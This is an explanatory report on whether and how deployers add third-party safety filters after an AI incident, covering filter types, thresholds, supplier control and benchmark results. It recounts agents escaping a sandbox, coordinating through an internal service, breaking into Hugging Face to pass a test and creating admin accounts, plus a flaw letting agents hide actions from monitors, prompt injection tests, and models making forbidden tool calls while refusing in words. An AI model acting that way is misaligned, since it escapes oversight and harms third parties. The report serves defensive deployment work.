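# Adding third-party safety filters to deployed AI systems after an incident

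## What a third-party safety filter is and why incidents hasten its adoption

A safety filter is software outside an AI model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or attempted actions, and blocks, alters or flags some of them. Suppliers also call these filters "guardrails" or "safety classifiers". A third-party filter comes from someone other than the deployer, the organisation that runs the AI system and is responsible for its use. A deployer whose system has just caused harm, or nearly caused it, may come under pressure to add such a filter within days, before anyone has tested it properly.

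In an invented example, a regional flood-recovery agency runs a website assistant that answers residents' questions from a library of leaflets. The assistant is also an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text, and it can book inspections and send text messages. On a Tuesday, a resident asks how to dry out a flooded ground floor. The assistant recommends running a petrol generator in the hallway with the windows shut, which could kill a household with carbon monoxide. The resident recognises the danger and sends a screenshot to a newspaper. By Wednesday morning, ministers want a fix by Friday, and someone at the agency has proposed buying a filter.

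### Where a filter can sit

A filter on user input can check the resident's question before the model runs. Blocking a prompt at this stage saves computing power, as Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of filters against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). In the flood case, an input filter has nothing to block because the question is innocent.

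Next the system searches the library and passes the closest matches to the model along with the question. A filter on retrieved documents can discard a passage before the model uses it. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how a deployer can have a filter check retrieved passages without generating a reply. Suppose the search finds a contractors' leaflet on powering industrial dryers from a generator on an open building site. The leaflet gives sound advice for its intended readers, and a filter would probably let it through.

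Dangerous advice first appears when the model writes its answer. A filter on the output can block it there, but this adds some delay because the filter has to wait for the text. Many assistants display words as the model produces them, which can be too early for the filter to block them. For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers a moderation service that returns scores for a streamed reply only after the whole reply is complete. A deployer who displays the words as they arrive will therefore have shown the user the advice before receiving the scores.

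The assistant then offers to text the resident a summary and calls its messaging tool. That message never passes through the chat window, so a filter on only the final reply can miss it. Microsoft places checkpoints at user input, tool call, tool response and output, though both tool checkpoints are still in preview. In Microsoft's example, an agent's tool calls go unscanned because its settings cover only input and output. The agent's settings also completely replace those of the underlying model, so strict settings on the model do not protect an agent with looser ones. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* adds a type that steers a conversation across several turns, and notes that input and output filters are the most common. A deployer who buys a filter in a hurry should therefore check whether it covers tool calls.

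### Rules, classifiers and models that read a policy

The simplest filters apply fixed rules, blocking any text that contains a listed word or matches a pattern, such as the format of a phone number. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon Web Services, describes word filters that match exactly the phrases a customer enters. The deployer supplies the list and can change it in minutes, and anyone can see why the filter blocked something. Harmful text that matches no rule still gets through. The flood agency could block the word "generator" by Wednesday lunchtime, but the filter would then also block replies that warn people never to run a generator indoors, and it would allow a reply that recommended a petrol-driven pump.

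A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned to separate harmful from harmless text from examples labelled by people. It usually returns a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's moderation service gives scores between 0 and 1 in thirteen categories, which cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A deployer only has to decide what to do at each score, so it can add a ready-made classifier quickly. But none of the thirteen categories covers sincere advice that is wrong. The generator reply contains no threat or hatred, so a classifier of this sort would most likely score it as harmless.

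Adding the missing category is slow. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of labelled examples, not on the written policy behind the labels. Changing the policy therefore requires retraining. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta, has 14 fixed categories. Deployers can exempt a category, but according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), any structural change requires retraining. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) call the interval between a new safety requirement and an updated classifier "alignment lag". Their example is a health start-up that wants to allow general wellness advice but refuse diagnoses. Its existing classifier may block both. Alignment lag is most awkward after an incident, which often reveals a requirement that nobody had written down.

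Language models that take a written policy as input shorten the wait. The deployer writes the rules in ordinary prose, and the filter model receives them with the text under review and returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, a model of this kind, when harms are new or changing and when a deployer has too few examples to train a classifier. Both conditions apply to the flood agency. Its staff could write "never advise anyone to run a fuel-burning engine indoors" on Wednesday and start testing the rule that afternoon. They would still have to know what to write, because a rule about engines does not cover mixing cleaning products or switching on wet sockets, and a general ban on dangerous advice relies on the filter model to judge what is dangerous, which the assistant itself failed to do.

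OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total computing power. OpenAI's remedy is to run small, fast classifiers first and pass only the text they flag to the slower model.

*SingGuard* (2026) warns that editing a filter's policy does not guarantee that its verdicts will change accordingly. In an experiment in *LPG* (2026), researchers deleted only the rules that a text had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. One specialised filter switched to "safe" in just 36% of cases. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 15 models identified exactly the right set of broken rules in only 54% of the easiest cases.

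Products often mix these methods. AWS combines word filters and classifiers with a "grounding" check, which compares a reply with the source that the system retrieved. This check is the most relevant to the flood agency's problem, but the source there was the contractors' leaflet, and the reply might well have passed as consistent with it.

### Threshold, miss rate and false-block rate

The deployer sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any item that the classifier scores above it. At a given threshold, the miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Suppose, as an invented example, that testers try two thresholds on the same 100 replies, 20 of them harmful in ways the filter's categories cover and 80 harmless.

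| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies blocked | 12 | 17 |
| Harmful replies let through | 8 | 3 |
| Harmless replies blocked | 2 | 8 |
| Harmless replies let through | 78 | 72 |
| Miss rate | 8 of 20 = 40% | 3 of 20 = 15% |
| False-block rate | 2 of 80 = 2.5% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. The table makes a lower threshold look better than it would usually be in deployment, because a fifth of the test items are harmful and live traffic rarely contains that many. Suppose the flood assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, 10 of them dangerous, and the same rates hold. At 0.8, the filter blocks 6 dangerous replies and about 250 harmless ones. At 0.5, it blocks 8 or 9 dangerous replies and 999 harmless ones, which means fewer than one in a hundred blocked replies is dangerous.

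Researchers and suppliers use other names for these rates. Wang and colleagues measure a "pass guardrail rate", which is the miss rate for jailbreak attempts, and a "false positive rate", which is the false-block rate. They also report an "attack success rate", which counts an attack only if it gets past the filter and the model then produces something harmful. Since models refuse some attacks unaided, the attack success rate can be much lower than the filter's miss rate, so a buyer should ask which one a supplier is quoting. Neither rate provides much information about innocent questions that receive bad answers.

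Many products replace the numerical threshold with words whose meanings differ between products, so an official who orders a filter "set to high" may get the opposite of what they intended. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" is the strictest setting and blocks anything the filter classifies as harmful with high, medium or low confidence. In an older version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, "High" blocked only high-severity content. Confidence and severity also measure different things, since a filter can be very confident that a remark is only mildly rude. Microsoft's default blocks medium and high severity. Its current overview labels one setting "least restrictive" although, by the accompanying definition, that setting flags the most content. Kumar (2025), a customer, complained on Microsoft's forum that the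 documentation and the settings screen disagreed and that four hours with support had left everyone confused, though this account is unconfirmed.

### Who supplies the filter and who controls it

A deployer can get a filter from the model developer (the company that built the underlying AI model), a specialist supplier, or an open-weight release (a trained model that anyone can download and run). The source largely determines who can inspect, change or switch off the filter.

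Model developers run some filters for their own purposes. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put real-time classifiers around a model to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic stated that these measures do not aim to address unrelated issues. It also said that it might change them, or turn them off if it found that the model fell below the relevant capability threshold, and it lets some users access the model without the classifiers' restrictions. The developer makes all of these decisions. A deployer who hears that "the model already has safeguards" learns very little about whether those safeguards apply to its own incident.

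Other developer filters are optional. With OpenAI's moderation service, the deployer sees the scores, sets its own thresholds and can stop using the service, while OpenAI controls the classifier. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading that classifier and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. The service can also return an error instead of a score, so the deployer has to decide beforehand whether traffic then stops (the filter "fails closed") or passes unfiltered ("fails open"). Cloud companies that host models keep more control in some respects. Microsoft, for example, lets customers adjust severity levels, but they need its approval to turn the filters off for models it sells directly.

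A specialist supplier typically rents out its filter as a service. In TrueFoundry's content moderation product, the customer picks from four categories and sets a severity threshold between 0 and 6, and the supplier runs the model. AWS's filter can work in much the same way, since a deployer can call it without using a model hosted by AWS. The customer can stop calling a rented filter at any time, but the supplier can also withdraw it. Google's Jigsaw unit is withdrawing Perspective API, a tool that scores comments for toxicity. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

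A safety filter released with open weights gives the deployer control over it. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss-safeguard under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and deploy it. A deployer with a copy can inspect it, keep the same version for years or switch it off, and OpenAI cannot take the copy back. The deployer can also run it on a closed military network, which a service hosted on the public internet cannot reach. But the deployer must provide the hardware and staff, and must notice for itself when the filter no longer suits the traffic.

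Organisations that buy a finished assistant may have less control than any of these arrangements offers. In Slack, the workplace messaging product, administrators can set the content safety filters for AI features to Maximum, Default or None. Slack's other safeguards stay on at every setting.

### What incident pressure changes

Incident pressure is the demand to act within hours or days because harm has occurred, has nearly occurred or is continuing. It shortens testing first. A deployer with more time could run a new filter in shadow mode for weeks, recording its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. The flood agency has until Friday, so it may have time for little more than asking the assistant the generator question, checking that the filter blocks the answer and trying a few variations. This tests the filter only on the failure that is already known.

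Pressure also narrows the choice of suppliers. The agency will probably look first at whatever its cloud contract includes, because staff can turn that on without a new purchase. A ready-made classifier for hate and violence would take the least effort, but it has no category for this failure. A filter that works from a written policy suits the problem better, though somebody has to write the policy and set up the model.

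Another reason is the wish to be seen to act. Ministers have to answer questions in public, and they can point to a filter with a name and an installation date. Removing the contractors' leaflet from the library might protect residents more, but it is harder to announce. Still, people who depend on a public service reasonably want to know that somebody has responded, and a visible response may keep a useful service open.

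Waiting also exposes residents to harm, which the invented figures let us estimate roughly. At 10 dangerous replies a day, 140 would reach residents if the assistant ran unfiltered during two weeks of careful testing. Immediately switching on a filter with a 40% miss rate would stop 84 of those, but it would also block about 3,500 harmless replies. However, the 40% came from a test on harms within the filter's categories. If the filter has no category for bad safety advice, nearly all of the 140 could get through, and residents would still lose the 3,500 harmless replies.

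## Deciding whether to filter, restrict or stop the system

Before calling a supplier, the flood agency's staff can spend an hour or two tracing how the generator advice reached the resident and working out what a filter would have received along the way. They might also find a quicker fix.

### The first hours

Staff should first describe the failure plainly, including what went into the system, what came out, who acted on it or nearly did, and what harm could follow. "The assistant told a resident to run a petrol generator in a hallway with the windows shut" is specific enough to test, while "The assistant produced unsafe content" is so vague that almost any safety product would sound relevant. Staff should also copy the logs, retrieved documents and settings before changing anything, because a repair can destroy evidence.

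They then trace the failure from the question through the retrieved documents, the reply and any tool call to the people who used the result. In the flood case, they trace it from the contractors' leaflet to the reply and the text message.

At each point, staff ask whether a filter could have distinguished this item from a harmless one using only the information available there. A rough test is to show the item to a competent person who knows nothing else about the case. A fire officer would object to the generator reply at once, so a filter with the right written policy has a chance of blocking it. The officer would see nothing wrong with the leaflet. When a competent reader can't spot the problem, a filter with the same information will probably miss it too, or catch it only by blocking a great many harmless items.

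After that, staff can compare a filter with the alternatives.

| Measure | What the flood agency would do | Main cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Block replies that recommend running engines indoors | Some sound replies disappear | The assistant gives dangerous advice that the policy does not mention |
| Withdraw a feature | Turn off advice and keep inspection bookings | Residents must look elsewhere for advice | Advice slips into booking conversations |
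| Narrow access | Let only call-centre staff use the assistant | Longer telephone queues | Staff repeat a bad answer |
| Add human checks | Have an officer approve each reply | At a minute each, 10,000 replies a day would occupy 21 people full time | Tired officers approve bad replies |
| Stop | Take the assistant down | Residents lose bookings as well as advice | Residents turn to worse sources |

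The agency can combine these options. On Wednesday morning it would probably do best to remove the leaflet and turn off advice while leaving bookings open. This would block the generator reply and any dangerous advice nobody has noticed yet, and staff can reverse it in minutes. If the software can't separate advice from bookings, the agency should take the whole assistant down until it can. Staff should also search the logs for other residents who received similar advice and contact them, since a filter can't retract replies already sent.

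How far staff should go depends on how well they understand the failure. If they can show that one leaflet caused it, a narrow measure may be enough. If they can't say how many other replies are affected, they need a measure that works without that information, such as withdrawing the feature or stopping the system.

### A misidentified cargo

Some failures contain nothing that a harmful-content filter could detect. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story from September 2026, describes a near-miss that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report, which one source told CNN "almost started a war", had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express's summary of the CNN story, armed personnel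 were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report again. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

This account relies on anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to CNN.

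The published details are enough to trace the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave the chatbot information from the ship's manifest, along with classified signals intelligence and open-source material, and the chatbot drew the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which the officials who received it treated as ordinary intelligence.

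An input filter would have checked a manifest and some intercepts, which are normal material for an analyst. An output filter would have checked a sober statement about cargo, which fits none of the usual harm categories. A filter tuned to nuclear weapons might have reacted to the subject, but it would have reacted the same way to an accurate report, which a command that watches for such cargoes needs to receive.

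A grounding check addresses the problem more directly. To take a hypothetical example, if the manifest listed pump parts and the chatbot called them centrifuge parts, the check might have flagged the mismatch. However, intelligence analysis routinely draws conclusions that no single document states, so the check would also flag many sound inferences. It would probably not have helped when the analyst used AI to write the report, because the source for that step was the chatbot's own finding, and a faithful write-up of a false finding would pass.

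More experienced analysts caught the mistake by going back to the underlying information, so the most promising remedies are human checks and limits on use. The command could require analysts to mark any report that AI helped to write, and have a second analyst compare its main claims with the original documents before release. It could also require independent confirmation before an AI-assisted report can set off an operation. A commander could order all of this the same day without buying anything. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons made a similar demand, calling for investigations by inspectors general and for "strong tradecraft standards", meaning professional rules for how analysts source and check their claims.

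Human checks can fail too. An analyst handled this report from the start and still passed the error on, and the check that worked came only when aircraft were already flying. Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI, which is Pentagon policy, pushes analysts to produce and share information faster, and sources worried that some analysts rely on AI answers without checking them. A useful checker needs the original documents, enough time to read them and the authority to hold the report back.

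### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack

In the second case, by contrast, a filter could have detected much of what went wrong, but OpenAI stopped and restricted its systems first. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and had switched off the filters it uses in its products, because they would have blocked the activity it wanted to measure. The agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

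A narrower repair had already failed by then, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator access to Artifactory. They took it offline, removed the login that agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and started a rebuilt version. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

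A filter written on 5 July to block the known technique would probably have had the same weakness, because the agents later found techniques that the responders did not know about. Repeated attempts also make filtering harder, since an attacker may need only one success. In a hypothetical case where a filter blocks 99% of escape attempts and agents make 500, an average of five would succeed.

OpenAI went much further after another alert on 19 July. On 20 July it stopped the active tests, removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran and cut off that environment's outbound network access. By 23 July it had shut down the known workloads that used the same family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that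 agents had used for messages, which a filter on the agents' new outputs would not have done.

Restricting access was also easier to test than adding a filter. Staff can check whether a machine can reach the internet, but they could not have established in an afternoon how often a new filter would miss an unfamiliar attack. However, OpenAI had tested the original sandbox and the agents still got out, which is a good reason to shut down the models as well as close the network.

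OpenAI added monitoring after pausing some of its work, largely as a condition of restarting. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In the new monitoring system, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued during the pause.

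This case offers some support for using filters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, a product feature that has a second model review risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But OpenAI ran these tests itself after the incident, and it had used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of this specific behaviour.

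An alert is also of little use if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several signals that the company missed or failed to act on, and the scan of 27 June had set off an alarm. In June, the test continued when there was doubt. OpenAI now expects responders to an alert of the highest severity to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The flood agency could adopt the same rule for its assistant at no cost.

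A deployer that stops a system should write down what would justify restarting it and who may approve the restart. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that laboratories should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period. Later events support her argument. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October with internet access barred. Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, which assess AI safety, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws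 affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI therefore had good reason to keep the internet restriction even with the monitors in place.

### Acting now or testing first

Many deployers will decide to keep the system running and will have a filter that might detect the failure. They can switch the filter on at once or test it first. A short calculation can help them choose. All the figures in the following example are invented.

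Suppose that the failure causes £20,000 of harm a day. The filter would prevent a share *r* of that harm, but its false blocks would cost £3,000 a day. Testing takes 10 days. There is a 10% chance that the filter has a serious defect that testing would have caught, such as blocking emergency messages, and that defect would cost £400,000. The filter will be running after 10 days whether or not it is tested first, so only those 10 days matter.

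Acting now gains 10 × (20,000*r* − 3,000), or 200,000*r* − 30,000. The expected loss from the defect is 10% of £400,000, or £40,000. Acting now therefore pays only if 200,000*r* is more than 70,000, or *r* is more than 0.35.

| Over 10 days | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | £100,000 | £40,000 |
| Cost of false blocks | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Expected cost of a defect | £40,000 | £40,000 |
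| Result of acting now | £30,000 gain | £30,000 loss |

At *r* = 0.2, the filter still prevents more harm than its false blocks cause, so it looks worthwhile if the defect is ignored. A deployer also can't calculate *r* for this incident by subtracting a supplier's published miss rate from one, because the supplier measured that rate on its own test material. A filter that catches 90% of hate speech would have an *r* close to zero for the ship's cargo. At *r* = 0, acting now loses £70,000.

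In the first days, staff usually have to guess *r*. Suppose they think the filter is equally likely to prevent half the harm or, because it lacks the right category, none of it. The average *r* is then 0.25, and turning the filter on immediately loses £20,000 on average. If a one-day check could show whether the filter works, staff would turn it on only if it did. It would then run for the remaining nine days and bring in £63,000, less the £40,000 expected cost of a defect, for a net gain of £23,000. Since this happens half the time, waiting a day for the check gains £11,500 on average.

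Shadow mode can improve the result even when *r* is known to be 0.5. Suppose two days in shadow mode would reveal half of all serious defects. The deployer then has a 5% chance of finding a defect and leaving the filter off, and a 5% chance of switching on a filter with an undetected defect. Eight days of filtering are worth £56,000. Allowing for both possibilities, the expected result is about £33,000, slightly better than the £30,000 from acting at once. The advantage disappears if shadow mode finds few defects, which may happen because some faults appear only when a filter starts blocking.

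The calculation measures all harm in money, which works best when the harm is frequent and repairable. It suits a shop that loses £20,000 a day to wrongly promised refunds. The same average daily loss could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a £20 million disaster. Over 10 days, the chance of that disaster is about 1%, and a filter with *r* at 0.5 would halve it. If the disaster is a death or a clash between nuclear powers, many people would refuse to accept the risk with or without the filter, and a positive expected value should not persuade them.

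The calculation also assumes that the system stays on. Stopping it for the 10 days would prevent all £200,000 of harm, but the deployer would lose the value of the service for that time. With *r* at 0.5, stopping is better than adding the untested filter now if the service is worth less than £17,000 a day. If it is worth £10,000 a day, stopping gains £100,000, compared with £30,000 for the filter.

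### Whether an imperfect filter is better than none

People who favour quick adoption argue that a filter only has to improve on what is there now. If the flood assistant must keep answering questions, each dangerous reply the filter blocks may spare a household from harm, and the replies it misses would have reached residents anyway. They say that waiting for a thorough test exposes residents to a known danger to avoid a possible one. Security practice offers some support for this view. OpenAI concluded from the July attack that no single control is fully reliable and that organisations need several independent ones, so a new layer can be worth having even if it fails often.

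This is a strong argument when the service will stay on with or without the filter, provided that the filter can detect the failure and that its false blocks and defects do no more harm than it prevents. The usual reply is that buying the filter can affect whether the service stays on. A minister who would have closed the assistant on Wednesday may leave it open because a filter is coming on Friday. In the invented example, a filter with *r* at 0.5 still lets through £10,000 of harm a day. Over 10 days, it prevents £100,000 of harm if the service would otherwise have run unfiltered, but allows £100,000 of additional harm if the service would otherwise have closed.

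OpenAI's early July repair shows how this can happen, although it was a security patch and not a filter. Responders fixed the faults they knew about, testing resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. The visible fix made it easier to continue testing before anyone understood the problem. This is only one case, and the leaders who handled the repair did not yet understand that agents were coordinating through Artifactory. They might have stopped the tests if they had.

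The disagreement depends on what the deployer would do if no filter were for sale. Officials should state this in writing before they approve a purchase. If they would keep the service open because people depend on it, a partial filter may well help. If they would close it, they should close it now and consider the filter when they decide whether to reopen.

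## What independent tests show filters catch and miss

A deployer that keeps its system running has to guess *r*, the share of harm that a filter would prevent. Independent tests can narrow the guess on the first day, but their results vary widely. The same version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 22% of harmful items in one study and 85% in another. The two studies used very different material, so a deployer needs to know what a filter was tested on before relying on its score.

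### Ten open filters on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten open-weight filters. Each filter judged 1,445 English prompts once, 935 of them harmful and 510 harmless. Most of the harmful prompts came from public collections of jailbreaks, and nearly all the harmless ones came from ordinary conversations with an assistant. Another 145 prompts, all but ten of them harmful, were new. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545, apparently because it includes 100 harmless prompts that the totals leave out.)

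| Filter | Correct on all prompts | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts cleared | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
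| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.7% | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Llama Guard 7B (community copy) | 38.0% | 4.5% | 99.4% | not given | not given |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 64.7%, the share of prompts that are harmful, and that is better than seven of the ten filters. Several of the low scorers let nearly everything through.

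The study's best-known result is that filters are less accurate on new prompts than on public ones, with Qwen3Guard falling the most, by 57 points. Part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts. Most of the filters handle harmless conversations well, and these make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B did about equally badly on the harmful prompts in both sets, even though its overall accuracy fell 26 points. It caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, as calculated from the paper's tables.

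Most of the drop in the leading filters' scores remains after the same calculation. On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard's score falls from about 90% to about a third, WildGuard's from about 84% to about 40%, and Granite Guardian 3.3's from about 82% to just under half. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points either way, far too small to explain these drops.

It is less certain why the filters scored lower on the new prompts. Their developers may have trained them on the public prompts, in which case the high scores partly reflect memorisation. The new prompts may also be harder, because they state their harmful purpose less openly. Young acknowledges that the data don't establish the cause, and that prompts written for the study may favour attacks the author expected to work. In either case, the lower figure is the better guide for a deployer, because an incident usually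 involves something that isn't in a public test set, as the flood agency's generator question did.

Young suggests that the filters with the smallest drops, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B, may suit deployers who expect new attacks. This advice is risky because both failed to clear about a third of the harmless prompts. A filter that blocks readily will score well on a set of new prompts that is 93% harmful. If the same rates applied to the flood assistant's 10,000 daily replies, either filter would hold back around 3,500 harmless ones.

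A filter's accuracy can also depend on the instruction it is given. In a further test, five of the filters judged all the prompts under seven styles of instruction. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, with the worst result under a plain, generic instruction. A team connecting a filter in a hurry could easily write an instruction like that.

### When a filter answers the request

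Two of the filters sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict. Nemotron Safety 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. The answers included complete disinformation articles. Young suspects that these filters, which their developers adapted from chat models, revert to behaving like assistants. The percentages are approximate because they come from an automatic search for long, conversational responses, with only a sample checked by hand.

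How the deployer connects the filter determines whether anyone sees that text. Software that reads only the verdict will never display it, but the deployer again has to choose between failing open and failing closed when the verdict is missing. That choice makes a large difference for Granite Guardian 3.2, which caught 49.9% of harmful prompts but let through only 12.5%, according to the paper's error analysis. The remaining 38% presumably produced no readable verdict. Treating a missing verdict as "safe" means the filter misses half of the harmful prompts. Treating it as "unsafe" lowers the miss rate to 12.5% but raises the false-block rate from about 26% to 34%.

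### Security, delay and false blocks together

In a June 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues measured how much harm a filter prevents after accounting for the model's own refusals. They put nine filters, in 13 set-ups, around a small Meta model and ran nine kinds of attack against each. They also recorded the extra delay and memory use, and measured the false-block rate on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless requests that look alarming.

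With no filter, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. The best set-up, which used GuardReasoner to check inputs, reduced this to 13.5%, preventing about 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The original Llama Guard, also checking inputs, blocked about 30% of the attempts but reduced the success rate only to 22.7%, because the model would have refused most of those attempts anyway. SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to the prompt, raised the success rate to 30.3%.

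These figures are closer to *r* than a detection rate is, because they leave out harm that the model would have avoided without a filter. In the earlier invented example, switching on an untested filter was worthwhile only if *r* was above 0.35. Five of the 13 set-ups exceed that value. However, the average gives every kind of attack equal weight, the protected model is now old, and all the harm came from deliberate attacks, unlike the harm in the flood agency's case.

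The survey also found that stronger protection tends to require more memory, add more delay or block more harmless requests. GuardReasoner, which generates reasoning before giving a verdict, used the most memory and added some of the longest delays. Most of the other set-ups added half a second or less. SelfDefend, in one of its two modes, blocked 22.1% of the harmless requests that look alarming. GradientCuff had the highest false-block rate on ordinary instructions, at 8.3%.

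A deployer can sometimes block fewer harmless requests without changing filters, by checking the model's outputs instead of its inputs. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of the alarming but harmless requests when it checked inputs, and under 5% when it checked outputs. This is probably because an output check considers the model's reply as well as the request. Checking outputs does add the usual delay.

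Wang and colleagues combine their measurements into a single ranking, which would mislead anyone buying a filter after an incident. Prompt Guard ranks first because it is fast, uses little memory and rarely blocks harmless requests, although it let through 60% of attack attempts. GuardReasoner, when used to check inputs, ranks last despite having the lowest attack success rate. A deployer should compare filters on each measurement separately and decide which drawbacks it can accept.

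Determined users also defeat filters more often than fixed test sets suggest.

### Why judging text is poor preparation for judging actions

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B on material from agents. On a curated set of 60 labelled tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the acceptable calls. On AgentDojo, a public test that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, it flagged 54% of those instructions and 10% of the legitimate tasks.

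The second result, 54%, is about 19 of only 35 planted instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. The two results also don't directly compare text with actions, because the 60 curated items were already tool calls, while the AgentDojo items were bare instructions without the agent's earlier steps. The safest reading is that a filter's score on one set of violations does little to predict its score on another, even when both sets involve agents.

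Ray attributes the weak result to Llama Guard's categories, which describe harmful content and cover only some of the ways an agent can break its rules. A threat or a recipe for poison can be recognised as harmful from its text alone, but an action may be harmful because of who asked for it, who receives the result or what the agent has already done. "Cancel all of Thursday's inspections" is sensible if the flood agency's manager types it after a storm warning, but would be sabotage if it came from text hidden in a document that a resident had uploaded. A filter that receives only the sentence cannot tell these cases apart, however well trained it is to recognise abuse.

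Research on models' own refusals shows a similar gap between words and actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and collected 17,420 results. Every model sometimes refused a harmful request in writing while making the forbidden tool call. One cited data protection rules as it queried patient records and exported a document. They still found 219 such cases when the model's instructions told it to check that each action was authorised. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, found this gap in up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat.

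Both studies are relevant to where a deployer places a text filter, although neither tested one. A filter that checks only the final reply would pass a polite refusal while the tool call went ahead unchecked.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested fixed rules that specify who may use which tool and with what inputs, and that remove personal data from the results. The rules reduced leaks of personal information in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often. A deployer whose incident involved an action may benefit more from a short list of permitted calls than from a general text classifier, but it can write such a list only if it knows in advance what its agent should be allowed to do.

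### Commercial filters in 2026

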